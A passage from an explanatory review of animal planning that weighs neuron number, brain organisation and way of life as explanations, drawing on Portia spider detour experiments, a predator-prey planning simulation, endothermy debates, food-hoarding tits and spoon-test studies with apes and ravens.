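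| Centralised | Nematodes, flatworms | Mostly one way, from the senses through a brain to the muscles | Combining several senses, richer associative learning |
| Recurrent | Insects | In loops, so that output can return as input | Working memory, simple predictions of what an action will do |
| Laminated | Vertebrates, octopuses and their relatives | Through parallel loops that affect one another | Detailed predictions over several timescales |
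| Reflective | Humans | As above, but the brain can also change the routes for the task at hand | Learning how best to tackle a task |

Elementary planning first becomes possible with the third type. A planner has to predict the result of one action, then start the next prediction from that result. A one-way network could predict five steps ahead only if it had five copies of its predicting circuit in a row, while a network with a loop can run one copy five times. If the circuit takes 1,000 neurons, the one-way design needs 5,000 and the looped design needs 1,000, plus some memory for the earlier steps. The loop is slower, but Barron and colleagues point out that an animal can often spare time more easily than the energy that extra layers would use. The number of neurons a plan requires therefore depends on the wiring, and a modest brain with the right loops might plan further ahead than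 a larger one without them.

This account explains less about the animals in MacLean's study, nearly all of which have the same type of brain. Barron and colleagues put every vertebrate except humans, from goldfish to chimpanzees, in the fourth category. To explain why some mammals predict consequences better than others, they point to the expansion of the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the cortex, but that expansion is itself a change in size. They also concede that any history of brains is speculative, because brains don't fossilise. They think new types of organisation probably spread because they did existing jobs more efficiently, and that new abilities evolved later, so an insect can have loops and still not plan.

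### What clever birds and apes have in common

A closer comparison might show which features matter among vertebrates. Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose (2024) argue in *Why birds are smart* that crows and parrots perform about as well as great apes on a wide range of mental tests, despite having smaller brains. The two lineages separated long ago, and their brains are built differently. Most of a mammal's cortex is a sheet with six layers. Birds have something similar for processing what they see and hear, but the parts of the bird pallium most involved in thinking consist of clusters of cells. A layered cortex therefore seems unnecessary for clever behaviour. Features that both groups evolved separately are better candidates for explaining it, and Güntürkün and colleagues propose four.

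One feature of brain organisation that may support planning is a large number of associative neurons in the pallium. These lie between sensory and motor areas, so they can combine information without being tied to a single sight or action. A planner could use them to represent situations that are not in front of it. Crows have about twice as many as ostriches, whose brains are considerably larger. A crow has roughly as many associative neurons as a chimpanzee has prefrontal neurons, though Güntürkün and colleagues admit that this comparison favours the crow, because chimpanzees have associative neurons outside the prefrontal cortex too.

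Both groups also have an area that combines this information. In mammals it is the prefrontal cortex, and in birds it is the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL), a region near the back of the forebrain that connects to all the associative areas and to those that prepare movements. Neurons in the NCL respond to categories, numbers and abstract rules, and some represent what is about to happen instead of what has just happened. A planner needs something like this to remember a goal and apply the rules that link actions to results.

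The associative areas of both groups receive a dense supply of dopamine, a chemical messenger that carries feedback about successful actions and helps the brain select relevant information. This feedback could teach an animal the value of each path's outcome, which it needs to choose between the paths it searches. The feedback could equally strengthen a habit, so a dense supply of dopamine does not by itself favour planning over habit.

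The fourth feature concerns working memory, which holds information while the brain uses it. While a monkey remembers something, neurons in its prefrontal cortex fire in short bursts, which look like steady firing when averaged over many trials. Bursts with one rhythm accompany the storing of a new item, and bursts with another hold new input back. Güntürkün's group has found similar bursts in the NCL of crows. Someone thinking about the third step of a plan has to avoid overwriting the first two, and alternating between storing new items and holding back input might make that possible.

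The first item on the list is itself a matter of neuron number, so the list supports the organisational view less than it seems to. Güntürkün and colleagues count a more relevant set of neurons, much as Herculano-Houzel did when she excluded the elephant's cerebellum. A comparison of pigeons with crows shows how much may depend on the number of these neurons. Güntürkün and colleagues use a pigeon's brain to illustrate all four features, and pigeons seem to solve problems by much the same mental steps as crows. But pigeons learn more slowly, need more examples to grasp an abstract rule and have trouble applying what they know to new material. One measured difference between the two birds is that crows have more associative neurons.

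Finer differences in wiring may also separate crows from pigeons, but Güntürkün and colleagues say that researchers still need to compare the wiring of clever and less clever species within the same class. They call their list speculative. Two successful lineages can share features for many reasons, and nobody has tested whether a crow stops planning when one of the four features is removed. Researchers also dispute whether ravens plan at all, since some explain their best-known feats by associative learning.

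### An objection to the whole comparison

In *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, Barton and Barrett (2025) argue that both camps are asking a bad question. They compare the debate about neuron counts to an argument over whether an engine's size or its number of cylinders better measures its design. Either might predict how fast a car accelerates, but neither explains how engines work, and both become less useful when the comparison includes aircraft. In their view, brains evolved as whole networks for sensing and moving in a particular kind of body, so intelligence can't be compared across species separately from features such as eyes and hands.

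Some of their examples are hard to explain by counting only cortical neurons. In several branches of the ape family, the cerebellum grew rapidly relative to the neocortex. Another example is the A-not-B task, in which a subject must stop searching where an object used to be. Human babies who fail it can pass if an experimenter attaches weights to their arms at the right moment or stands them up instead of sitting them down, although neither change adds neurons. If posture can affect whether a baby passes, some of the differences among MacLean's 36 species may reflect the animals' bodies as much as their self-control.

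Barton and Barrett apply the same doubt to planning, which they regard as a human idea that psychologists have projected onto other species. That seems too strong if planning is defined narrowly, because an octopus and a crow might both choose actions by working out the consequences, even if they did so in entirely different ways. Barton and Barrett also warn that complex behaviour does not have to come from a complex mechanism. This is harder to dismiss, and it matters a great deal for the animals that seem to plan with the fewest neurons.

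### A spider on a tower

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often in the prey's own web, where the prey may kill them. They have unusually sharp eyes for their size. In the wild they sometimes take detours of more than a metre to reach a good position for an attack, and may begin by walking away from their prey.

A jumping spider's brain would fit on a pinhead. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Arthropod Intelligence?* that nobody has counted its neurons, but estimates for much larger spiders are only in the tens of thousands. That is fewer than a fruit fly has, and less than a thousandth of the goldcrest's total.

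Even this estimate needs care, because a smaller spider does not always have fewer neurons. In *Complex behavioral plasticity is not reduced in spiderlings with miniature brains*, Quesada-Hidalgo, Eberhard and Barrantes (2021) confined young orb-weaving spiders in tiny cylinders to see how they adapted their webs. The smallest weighed around 0.1 milligrams, against about 80 for an adult. The spiderlings changed at least seven independent features of the web, as adults do in tight spaces, and did so just as precisely. From published brain volumes and cell sizes, the researchers roughly estimate that young and adult spiders have similar numbers of neurons, because the young have smaller neurons and their brains take up a larger share of their bodies. They also mention another species whose smallest young seemed to forget lost prey sooner than larger ones did, which fits Chittka and Niven's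 suggestion that larger brains can store more information.

Tarsitano and Jackson (1997), in *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, tested whether *Portia fimbriata* chooses its detours or finds them by chance. Hill had suggested that a jumping spider with no straight path to its prey heads for whatever object will bring it closer. Tarsitano and Jackson therefore built some routes that began by leading away from the prey.

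Tarsitano and Jackson put a hungry spider in a pit on top of a wooden cylinder 25 centimetres high. When it climbed out, it could see two raised paths made of bent metal rod, each ending above a dish. A dead spider hung over one dish as prey, and a magnetic coil jiggled it until the live spider turned to look. The live spider then swivelled to point its main eyes at one thing after another, and climbed down. From the ground, it could no longer see the prey over the rim of the dish. In some arrangements it had to walk directly away from the prey to reach the right path, and in some it had to pass the start of the wrong path on the way. The researchers recorded which path's supporting pole it touched first.

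They tested 624 spiders in 12 arrangements. Each spider had grown up in the laboratory and took the test only once, so it could not have learned the answer. They wiped the apparatus with acetone between tests to remove scent trails. The spiders that chose a pole usually chose the right one. When the results were grouped by layout, they were statistically clear for five of the six layouts, and the sixth had too few successful tests. But many spiders touched neither pole. In difficult arrangements, more spiders failed to choose, while the share of wrong choices did not detectably rise.

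Spiders on the wrong path also gave up more often than spiders on the right one, even where neither group could see the prey. They stopped most often at the top of the first pole. Perhaps they remembered the direction of the prey and noticed that the path ahead did not match it.

Jackson and Fiona Cross later tested whether other jumping spiders could do the same. According to National Geographic (2016), the other species ignored the walkways that *Portia* used, so the researchers exploited the spiders' dislike of getting wet. In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) placed the tower on a platform surrounded by water, with one walkway leading to a box containing prey and the other to a box without prey. All 15 species they tested, including *Portia*, chose the correct walkway significantly more often than the wrong one. Cross and colleagues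 report that *Portia* chose correctly 251 times and wrongly 15 times. In those trials, the researchers emptied both boxes once the spider had left the tower, so it could not have found its way by looking at the prey.

A spider might still have a fixed tendency to take walkways whenever it has seen food. In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson (2019) tested this by offering one winding walkway and, in half the trials, a causeway straight across the water to the prey. Some spiders saw dead leaves instead of prey. A low wall at the back gave the spiders a dry way out.

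| What the spider saw | Went to the front edge, nearest the box | Took the winding walkway | Left by the back wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prey, with causeway | 49 | 11 | 9 |
| Prey, no causeway | 22 | 38 | 12 |
| Leaves, with causeway | 15 | 0 | 9 |
| Leaves, no causeway | 4 | 0 | 21 |

Most of the spiders that went after prey took the direct route when there was one and the detour when there wasn't, but 22 mistakenly went to the water's edge nearest the prey, where no path began. The researchers counted only trials in which the spider spent at least ten minutes on the tower and then walked fairly directly to its choice. This restriction helps to show that the spider decided before leaving, but it also means the figures don't represent every spider that climbed the tower.

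### Planning, or following a line with the eyes

Hill's rule cannot explain a spider that walks away from its prey, but a slightly more complex rule can. The spider can see the prey and the whole walkway from the top of the tower. It could look at the prey, trace the connected path back with its eyes until the path meets the platform, and remember that one spot. If its gaze reached a gap, it would start again from the prey. Once it had found the spot, it would walk there and follow the walkway.

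This rule would produce the right choice in all the tower experiments, and a spider could follow it without imagining itself on the walkway. Cross and Jackson's results fit the last part of the rule well. Once a spider had reached the walkway, it seemed simply to follow it, and the presence of the causeway made no detectable difference to whether it finished.

The rule would also explain how so few neurons could be enough. In *Extended spider cognition*, Japyassú and Laland (2017) argue that small animals need less brain tissue because their bodies and surroundings do some of the processing. Their main example is the web, which they treat as part of a web-building spider's mind. *Portia*'s walkway would play a similar role by preserving the order of the steps, so that the spider has to remember only where to begin.

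Cross and colleagues reply, with separate evidence, that *Portia* relies on internal representations. In one experiment, a spider approached a lure made from one kind of prey, and the researchers then hid the lure behind a shutter for 90 seconds. When the shutter rose to reveal a different species, or the same species in a different colour, fewer spiders attacked than when nothing had changed. Turning the same prey to face another way made no difference. In another experiment, spiders were less willing to finish a detour if the number of prey had changed from one to two, or from two to three, while the prey was out of sight. They did not react to a change from three to four, or even from three to six. Up to 21 minutes could pass between the first look and the second.

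So a spider remembers its prey, including roughly how many there were. But the tracing rule also needs memory, and remembering what was in a box is different from predicting where a series of moves will lead. These experiments count against the idea that *Portia* only reacts to what is in front of it, but they don't show that it works through the steps of a route in its head.

Another reply is that when two explanations fit the behaviour equally well, scientists have no good general reason to favour the simpler one. Mikhalevich, Powell and Logan (2017) argue this in *Is behavioural flexibility evidence of cognitive complexity?* and want researchers to consider evolutionary evidence as well. If distantly related animals in similar circumstances have repeatedly evolved a complex ability, another animal that lives the same way is more likely to have it. *Portia* hunts dangerous prey, which might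 give it a strong reason to think before moving. But this only makes planning more likely, and a better experiment could distinguish between the two explanations directly. Researchers could let a spider see half of each path from one place and the other half from another, so that it never saw a complete path at once. A spider that can only trace a visible line should then choose at random, whereas one that plans could join the halves in memory.

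The experiments so far show that a spider with perhaps tens of thousands of neurons in its brain can pick the first step of a detour, remember it and carry it out with the goal out of sight. This counts as planning if the spider works out the route in its head rather than reading it off the scene, but the tracing rule fits the results about as well as planning does.

### Doing it at all and doing it widely

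Even if *Portia* does plan, it may do so only when hunting. Brain organisation might determine whether an animal can plan at all, while extra neurons might let it plan in more kinds of situation. Cross and colleagues mention a related argument that general intelligence requires more brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy, so very small animals should tend to have abilities with a single use.

When *Portia* invades a web, it plucks the silk in different patterns until one brings the resident spider into a good position. One experiment tested whether *Portia* would also use trial and error on a problem unrelated to food. Researchers put spiders on a small island in a tray of water, with a ring of dry land around it. A spider could leave by leaping or swimming, and the researchers had decided at random which method would work. If the spider used that method, they made waves with a plastic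 scoop to help it across, and if it used the other, they washed it back.

Two *Portia* species and five related species that also pluck webs by trial and error solved the problem. They tended to repeat a method that had worked and switch after one that failed. Two other relatives, which are not known to deceive prey in this way, showed no sign of solving it. Within one *Portia* species in the Philippines, spiders from a lowland rainforest with many kinds of prey used trial and error more than those from a mountain pine forest, both in webs and on the island.

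An animal with a tiny brain can therefore apply a skill that probably evolved for hunting to an unfamiliar problem. But the island task tests trial and error. The spider learns what leaping achieves by trying it, so the result is not evidence that it plans outside hunting.

Bees have a wide range of abilities for animals with roughly a million neurons. Live Science's *Bigger Brains Not Always Smarter* reports that honeybees can count, sort pictures such as human faces into categories, and understand "same" and "different". Barron and colleagues add that bees can find their way around after a few short flights. Some of these abilities may depend on working memory. Earl (2023), in *Humans, fish, spiders and bees inherited working memory and attention*, suggests that working memory may not need a complex brain and could go back to an ancestor that vertebrates shared with insects and spiders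 more than 600 million years ago. If so, holding something in mind takes little brain tissue, and animals differ in how much they can hold and what they can do with it. However, none of these abilities requires bees to work out the consequences of an action before taking it, so they are better evidence about learning than about planning.

The evidence that more neurons give an animal broader abilities comes mainly from birds. Pigeons and crows appear to think in similar ways, but crows, which have more associative neurons, learn faster and apply what they learn more widely. Bird species with more neurons also tend to innovate more. Neither finding isolates planning, and crows and pigeons differ in many ways besides their neurons.

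Cross and Jackson's leaf trials come closest to testing whether *Portia* chooses routes for a purpose other than reaching food. The spiders that saw only leaves seemed to want to leave. Without the causeway, 21 out of 25 went to the back wall, which was a way out. When the causeway was present, 15 out of 24 tried it, apparently as another exit. They evidently chose routes to suit a different aim. But reaching the way out never required a detour, so the trials didn't show whether a spider would first walk away from an exit to reach it. Blocking the back wall and making the winding walkway the only escape would test this.

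## The view that a species' way of life decides whether it plans

A spider that hunts other spiders in their own webs has an obvious use for planning, while a mussel fixed to a rock has hardly any. Some biologists think these differences largely explain which animals plan, and that brain size evolved to match the need for planning.

On this view, natural selection should favour planning only where it improves an animal's choices enough to outweigh its disadvantages. Planning is slower than acting from habit, so an animal that stops to think may miss food or be caught by a predator, and the neurons involved need energy. For planning to be worthwhile, the animal must notice things early enough to have time to think, and its circumstances must change often enough to make habits unreliable. If a den and a fruit tree stay where they are, an animal can plan a route between them a few times and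 then follow it out of habit. In a lineage with no use for foresight, extra planning circuits would only increase the need for food.

Comparing living species is a poor way to test this argument, because animals from different habitats usually have different ancestors and brains too. In a simulation, researchers can change the habitat and keep everything else the same.

### A hunted animal on a grid

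Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated a chase to find out where planning helps. They were interested in the move from water to land, which vertebrates began about 380 million years ago. Because air is much clearer than water, animals on land could see about a hundred times farther. A fish often has about a second to respond to whatever comes into view, while an animal on land may have a hundred times as long.

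In the simulation, a prey animal had to cross a grid of 15 × 15 cells to a refuge while a predator chased it. The predator started in a random place and moved about one and a half times as fast as the prey. It headed straight for the prey three-quarters of the time and otherwise moved mostly at random. The prey had a complete map and an accurate model of the predator's behavior.

One version of the prey planned before every move. It simulated taking a step, the predator's likely response, its own next step, and so on. It credited the outcome of each simulated chase to the first step, and used more of its remaining simulations to explore the steps that looked promising. When it could not see the predator, it ran these simulations from the various places where the predator might be. The researchers varied the number of states (arrangements of prey and predator) it could simulate before each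 move from 1 to 5,000.

Even 5,000 states are only enough to examine every option six moves ahead, since four possible directions per move give 4⁶ = 4,096 states. The shortest route to the refuge took 14 moves, and examining every option that far ahead would take about 268 million states.

The other version of the prey acted from habit. It drew on a store of complete paths that had led to safety before, usually choosing those that had worked best. If it could see the predator at the start, it considered only paths that had worked against a predator in that position. It then followed the chosen path to the end, whatever the predator did. The stored paths came from the best planner's successful escapes, so that worse information would not explain any difference between the two versions.

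To simulate open water, Mugan and MacIver left the grid empty and let the prey see between one and five cells ahead. Seeing farther made no detectable difference to prey that imagined 100 states, but it clearly helped prey that imagined 1,000 or 5,000. Yet the habit-driven prey survived about as often as the best planner at every visual range. Nearly all successful escapes followed the edge of the grid, a route that an animal can memorise.

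For land, the researchers added obstacles and let the prey see anything the obstacles did not block. They built 200 layouts across ten levels of clutter. The shares of blocked cells below follow from the paper's measure of clutter.

| Layout | Cells blocked | Successful escapes | Did planning beat habit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open water | None | Along the edges | No |
| Land, little clutter | Up to 5% | Much the same few paths | No |
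| Land, medium clutter | 8–15% | Many different paths | Yes |
| Land, heavy clutter | 19–32% | Much the same few paths | No |

Heavy clutter leaves few ways through, so the prey has little to decide. With a moderate number of obstacles, the prey has many possible routes, and the best one depends on where the predator is now. The planning prey hid behind obstacles, shuffled back and forth out of sight, and drew the predator to one side before making for the refuge. A prey following a stored path can't do this, because the path was right only for an earlier chase. But when the researchers limited the planning prey's sight to five cells or fewer in these layouts, it did no better than a habit-driven prey with unlimited sight.

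Mugan and MacIver then compared their layouts with published measurements of how gaps are distributed in real habitats. The layouts where planning did better than habit resembled savanna, with clumps of cover scattered over open ground. In those that resembled coral reefs, salt marshes or seabed with sparse vegetation, planning had no clear advantage. The comparison assumed that the water in a reef's gaps is as clear as air, so the difference came from the arrangement of the obstacles, not from murky water.

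An animal would not have to plan all the time to benefit from planning. The researchers also tested a prey animal that planned only when it entered or crossed well-connected parts of the grid, where many routes meet, and followed habits elsewhere. It survived about as often as one that planned before every move.

### From the simulation to real animals

The simulation shows that planning can help an animal in one kind of place and not in another, even when the animal's abilities stay the same. It cannot show that any of our ancestors lived under these conditions, or that animals that would have benefited from planning evolved it. It also leaves out the time lost to thinking, because the prey and predator took turns and the predator did not move while the prey imagined 5,000 futures. For a real animal, that lost time would reduce the advantage of planning, especially when the predator is close.

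The habits in the simulation were also unusually rigid. An ordinary habit can depend on where the predator is now, but the simulated prey would continue along its path even if the predator stepped in front of it. Prey with a separate response for each combination of the two animals' positions might have done much better. But it would need about 50,000 responses to cover every combination on 225 cells, and a single mistake can kill a prey animal that learns by trial and error.

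Live mice do some of what the simulated prey did. In *A robot-rodent interaction arena with adjustable spatial complexity*, Lai, Espinosa and colleagues (2024) had a robot chase mice and fire puffs of air at them. The mice took more varied paths and paused more when the robot and obstacles were present. They peeked round obstacles during the pauses, and they lured the robot into positions that made escape easier. In *Environmental complexity modulates information processing and the balance between decision-making systems*, Mugan, Hoffman and Redish (2024) found a related effect in rats, whose reliance on different ways of deciding shifted with the complexity of their surroundings. These results suggest that the right terrain brings out flexible behaviour in animals already capable of it. They don't show whether such terrain originally produced that capacity.

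The main difficulty for the account is that living on land has not been enough to make animals plan. Amphibians have been able to look through air for longer than any other vertebrates, yet they still have the Mauthner cells that trigger a fish's split-second escape, and nothing suggests that they plan much. Many reptiles live on land and see well, but Mugan and MacIver acknowledge that there is less evidence of planning in them than in mammals and birds. They suggest that reptiles may lack the computing power, because longer plans need much more of it. They also suspect that planning began in calmer situations than a chase, such as finding routes to food in a new territory.

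### Warm blood and the need for food

*Thought for food* (Osvath, Němec and colleagues, 2024) proposes the endothermic brain hypothesis to explain why birds and mammals differ so much from reptiles. Endothermic, or warm-blooded, animals heat their bodies from within. This ability evolved separately in dinosaurs and in the ancestors of mammals, and Osvath and colleagues associate it with a 20-fold increase in neurons in both. They think these neuron-rich brains evolved mainly to forage for more food.

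Osvath and Johansson (2024) argue in *A short natural history of mental time travels* that adding a large number of neurons, which use a lot of energy, seems worthwhile for a warm-blooded animal only if they bring in more energy than they use. Such an animal already uses about 20 times as much energy as a cold-blooded one and eats about ten times as much food, by weight, as an active reptile of the same size. A reptile can go without food for long periods, so it has less to gain from searching efficiently. It also can't travel far when the weather turns cold, so a detailed model of distant places would be of limited use.

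Under this hypothesis, an animal without a model searches for food more or less at random, while one with a model remembers what it has found in different places, at different times of day and in different weather, and can compare possible trips before setting out. Some of this needs only associative learning. A blackbird could learn to visit the lawn on wet mornings because it has found worms there on wet mornings before. A model becomes useful when the bird has to combine facts it has never encountered together, such as that the lawn is best after rain but a cat has moved in next door.

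Osvath and Johansson cite lifespan as a sign that the benefits of a large brain outweigh its burdens in warm-blooded animals. Bird and mammal species with larger brains for their body size tend to live longer, while reptile species with relatively larger brains tend to die sooner, perhaps because the brain takes energy that the rest of the body needs. But this is a correlation, and a long life may also give an animal more time to benefit from a large brain.

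The largest weakness of the hypothesis is that it rests on two events. Warm blood was only one of many changes in the ancestors of birds and of mammals. It also cannot explain every increase in neurons, because two of the four that Kverková and colleagues found occurred in groups whose ancestors were already warm-blooded.

### The fossil objection

*Endothermy, neuron counts, and other issues* argues that warm blood and bigger brains do not appear at around the same time in the fossil record, as they should if warm-blooded animals needed bigger brains to feed themselves. Palaeontologists infer warm blood from signs such as the structure of fossil bone, chemical traces and feather-like coverings, and the size and shape of a brain from the cavity that held it. The paper lists nine fossil groups with evidence of warm blood, including the long-necked dinosaurs, ichthyosaurs, plesiosaurs and early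 relatives of crocodiles. Seven of the nine show no marked enlargement of the brain. The exceptions are pterosaurs and a small branch of the dicynodonts, distant relatives of mammals.

Theropods, the mostly meat-eating dinosaurs from which birds descend, are the clearest example. They were apparently warm-blooded by the Triassic period, yet some still had small brains with a primitive shape about 150 million years later. *Majungasaurus*, one of the last theropods other than birds, seems to have had a brain much like a crocodile's. Brains did grow in the theropod branch that led to birds and in the closest relatives of mammals, which the list leaves out, but warm-bloodedness seems to have evolved at least partly before the larger brains in both groups.

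The paper was a reply to *T. rex cognition was T. rex-like* by Jensen, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), a team that includes Osvath. Jensen and colleagues give warm blood a major role in the evolution of the brain. They also suggested that the ancestors of birds and mammals drove each other to greater mental ability by competing for food. Fossils give this little support, since brains began to grow in the mammal line in the Middle Triassic and grew gradually in the bird line during the Jurassic and Cretaceous. The critics disagree about how seriously their objections weaken the hypothesis. In their joint paper, they call its theoretical framework sound, but one of them, Darren Naish, writes in Tet Zoo's *The Continuing Debate on Dinosaur Cognition* that the idea is so flawed that it should probably be considered wrong.

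Supporters of the hypothesis can fairly point out that a skull cavity does not show how many neurons a brain had or how they were connected. In many of these animals the brain also filled only part of the cavity, so even the brain's size is uncertain. But this defence also means that fossils could confirm very little of the hypothesis.

A better response may be to weaken the claim. Song, Griesser and van Schaik (2025), in *Parental investment and body temperature explain encephalization in vertebrates*, argue that warm blood made large brains easier to sustain but did not make them necessary. A cold brain works less well than a warm one but uses nearly as much energy, so it takes a larger share of a cold animal's total energy use. A growing brain also needs a lot of energy, and young animals can meet that need more easily if their parents supply the energy. Across 1,059 vertebrate species,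 brains were larger for a given body size in animals with warmer bodies and larger newborns, and the two effects strengthened each other. On this account, warm blood probably evolved for other reasons, such as flight in birds and activity at night in mammals. Many warm-blooded lineages could then have kept small brains because larger ones would not have helped them.

Song and colleagues also tested whether metabolic rate, the speed at which an animal uses energy, directly affects brain size. They found no direct effect in 177 bird species and 240 mammal species. This is only weak evidence against the idea that animals that use energy faster evolve bigger brains. Body mass accounts for more than 94% of the variation in metabolic rate within each group, which leaves only small differences to test, and the hypothesis concerns the much larger gap between warm-blooded animals and reptiles.

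Their study also creates a problem for the way-of-life view in general. Even birds and mammals with the simplest diets and social lives have much larger brains for their size than fish whose diets and social lives are more complicated. A demanding way of life does not produce a large brain if the animal can't sustain one.

### Birds that hide their food

Differences between close relatives are easier to interpret. Most tits and chickadees, which are small woodland birds, survive the winter by hiding food in autumn. A willow tit may hide 50,000 seeds and insects in a year, each in a separate place. Great tits and blue tits don't hide food and eat whatever they can find.

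Food-storing birds rely on memory to recover what they have hidden. *Food hoarders and non-hoarders in Paridae* (Brodin, 2025) describes an experiment in which marsh tits hid sunflower seeds with a cap over one eye. They later found the seeds at the normal rate if the same eye was still covered, but did no better than chance if the researchers had moved the cap to the other eye. In these birds each eye sends its signals to the opposite side of the brain, so moving the cap blocked visual signals to the side that had received them during hiding. The hippocampus, a forebrain region that helps animals remember places, seems to be essential for recovering food. *Adding the neuro to cognition*, a 2022 review, reports that chickadees with damage to it have trouble finding what they stored.

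Brodin compared hippocampus size in ten species. It averaged 2.25 cubic millimetres per gram of body mass in the most specialised hoarders, 1.17 in moderate hoarders and 1.04 in species that store nothing. Dividing by body mass probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the great tit is nearly twice as heavy as the willow tit and brain regions do not usually grow in proportion to the body. The comparison did not include whole-brain size. Still, the way-of-life view predicts such a doubling of one region among similar birds if selection enlarges the part that a species' diet makes useful.

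Birds that specialize in storing food are not better at every mental task. Great tits, which don't store food, learn faster by watching other birds and invent more ways of getting food. In winter, some drum on the fronts of beehives and eat the bees that come out. Great tits are also better than marsh tits at remembering where they have watched other birds hide food. Brodin suggests that small birds can't be good at everything, because brain tissue uses a lot of energy and winter nights are long. However, the black-capped chickadee of North America both stores food and readily exploits new kinds. Great tits don't live there, and Brodin thinks their absence may have allowed chickadees to become more adventurous.

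The evidence on the hippocampus is less consistent than these averages suggest. A 2005 study by Brodin found no correlation between hippocampal volume and how much food black-capped chickadees and willow tits store. *How Can We Study the Evolution of Animal Minds?*, a 2016 review, describes the first comparisons between hoarding and non-hoarding species as equivocal, and notes that hoarders did not always have clearly better spatial memory. Researchers have often measured the hippocampus relative to the rest of the forebrain, but their two methods of measuring the forebrain give very different results.

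A bird can remember its hiding places perfectly without planning. It can store food because autumn triggers an urge to do so, without foreseeing the winter. *Hoarding titmice predominantly use Familiarity, and not Recollection, when remembering cache locations* (2023) concludes that tits mostly recognise a hiding place as familiar when they come across it, rather than recalling it beforehand, which they would need to do to plan a morning round. Some jays may store food with the next morning in mind, but this is disputed. The tits show that diet can shape a particular mental ability, and planning might have evolved in the same way.

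### How the three explanations fit together

Explanations based on way of life are easy to invent afterwards. Once someone knows that an animal plans, they can make almost any habitat seem to require foresight, and if a species doesn't plan, they can say it had no need to. In the simulated chase, researchers avoided this problem by measuring clutter first and then testing whether planning helped. Comparisons of living animals rarely follow that order, though among MacLean's primates, species with more varied diets did score better on self-control.

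A need for planning also doesn't determine how a brain meets it. In the chase, an animal benefits from predicting several moves ahead, which requires circuits that can feed one prediction into the next. It also benefits from examining more possibilities, at least up to 5,000 states, and extra neurons might make that possible. The need, the circuits and the neurons could therefore have evolved together. An animal with a slightly better model of its surroundings finds more food, the food supports more neurons, and the neurons allow it to compare more trips, which helps more if the animal can travel far. A reptile that hunts in savanna may need to plan but be unable to support the extra neurons. *Portia* may have both the need and sharp eyes, and require very few neurons because its problem is so narrow.

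If the three evolved together, species with more neurons should tend to plan more even if their way of life is the underlying cause, so a correlation between neuron count and planning would not settle which explanation is right. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to compare animals with similar numbers of neurons in habitats that reward foresight to different degrees, and animals with different numbers of neurons in the same habitat.

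## Whether the animal experiments show planning or learned association

Such comparisons need a reliable test for planning, and researchers disagree about whether one exists. Apes, ravens, crows and jays have all behaved in experiments as if they were preparing for the future, but some researchers think associative learning could explain nearly all of this behavior. If they are right, perhaps only humans plan, in which case neuron number cannot predict differences in planning ability among other animals.

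### Taking a tool for later

The best-known experiments use the spoon test, which an animal passes if it takes an object that is useless now but will be useful later. The name comes from a story about a girl who dreams she can't eat the pudding at a party because she has no spoon, and takes a spoon to bed the next night.

Mulcahy and Call gave this test to bonobos and orangutans in 2006. Lind (2018) describes the procedure in *What can associative learning do for planning?* An ape first learned to get a reward from an apparatus by inserting a tube. The researchers then blocked the apparatus and offered the ape the tube along with three useless objects. After it chose, they moved it to a waiting room and removed any objects it had left behind. An hour later they let it back in, and it could get the reward only if it had brought the tube. A second experiment lengthened the wait to 14 hours,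 and a third used a hook for reaching a bottle. The apes chose the right tool more often than the 25% expected from guessing.

In 2017, Kabadayi and Osvath taught ravens to put a stone into an apparatus for food and to trade a bottle cap with a person for food. The ravens then had to choose the stone or the cap over three useless objects and wait 15 minutes or 17 hours before using it. Their scores were nearly perfect with the 17-hour wait. In some trials the choices also included a small piece of food, and the ravens usually took the stone or cap instead.

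Critics object that the stone and the cap were the only objects offered that had earned the ravens the better food. A raven could take the stone because it had come to like stones, without thinking about the future. *New Caledonian crows plan for specific future tool use* (Boeckle, Schiestl and colleagues, 2020) cites a study of children that supports this objection. The children saw a problem and then chose between two objects that had both been valuable to them, only one of which would solve it. Those under five chose at random, although they clearly remembered the problem. Children of that age who pass the ordinary spoon test may therefore just be picking the only object they value.

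### How a tool becomes valuable in itself

Lind simulated the ape and raven experiments to see whether an animal with no foresight would get the same results. The simulated animal stores two kinds of value. One, v, is the value of doing a particular thing with an object in view, such as taking a tube. The other, w, is the value of seeing the object at all. After each step, both values move towards the value of whatever the animal meets next:

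v ← v + α(u′ + w′ − v)

w ← w + α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here u′ is the inborn value of the next thing (6 for good food, 0 for a tool), w′ is its learned value, and α is the learning rate, which Lind set at 0.2. The first line is the ordinary rule for updating a stored value, with w′ added. This addition lets value spread backwards along a chain of actions. Food makes the apparatus valuable, which then makes taking the tube valuable. Psychologists call this conditioned reinforcement. Animal trainers rely on it when they use a clicker, because a rabbit that has often heard a click before food will work just to hear the click.

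The table shows a simplified version of Lind's simulation, without its small penalties for effort. The animal repeatedly takes the tube, meets the apparatus, uses the tube and gets food. The value of taking any object starts at 1. The animal then chooses between the tube and three useless objects, picking each with a probability proportional to eᵛ, where v is the value of taking that object.

| Rewarded runs | Value of seeing the apparatus | Value of taking the tube | Chance of choosing the tube |
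|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 4.0 | 1.9 | 45% |
| 10 | 5.4 | 3.9 | 85% |
| 20 | 5.9 | 5.6 | 97% |

If the animal has also handled each useless object five times and got nothing, its chance of choosing the tube rises to 62% after five runs and 92% after ten. This helps explain why the ravens outscored the apes. The ravens had at least 35 practice trials with the cap and five minutes to discover that the other objects were useless. The apes had as few as five practice trials with the hook and no chance to learn about the other objects.

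The same calculations also produce the ravens' apparent self-control. Lind gave the small piece of food a value of 2. After 35 rewarded runs, taking the cap has a value of almost 6, so the simulated bird picks the food only about 2% of the time. Because the cap has become more attractive than the food, the bird doesn't have to resist temptation. The delay makes little difference because stored values last for a long time and the animal doesn't have to keep anything in mind while it waits.

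These results depend on conditioned reinforcement. When Lind removed w, taking a tool never gained value because food did not follow immediately, so the simulated ravens increasingly took the small piece of food. The animals also continued to earn rewards during the tests, which kept the value of the right objects high. Lind chose the figures of 6 and 2, as nobody had measured how much the ravens preferred one food to the other.

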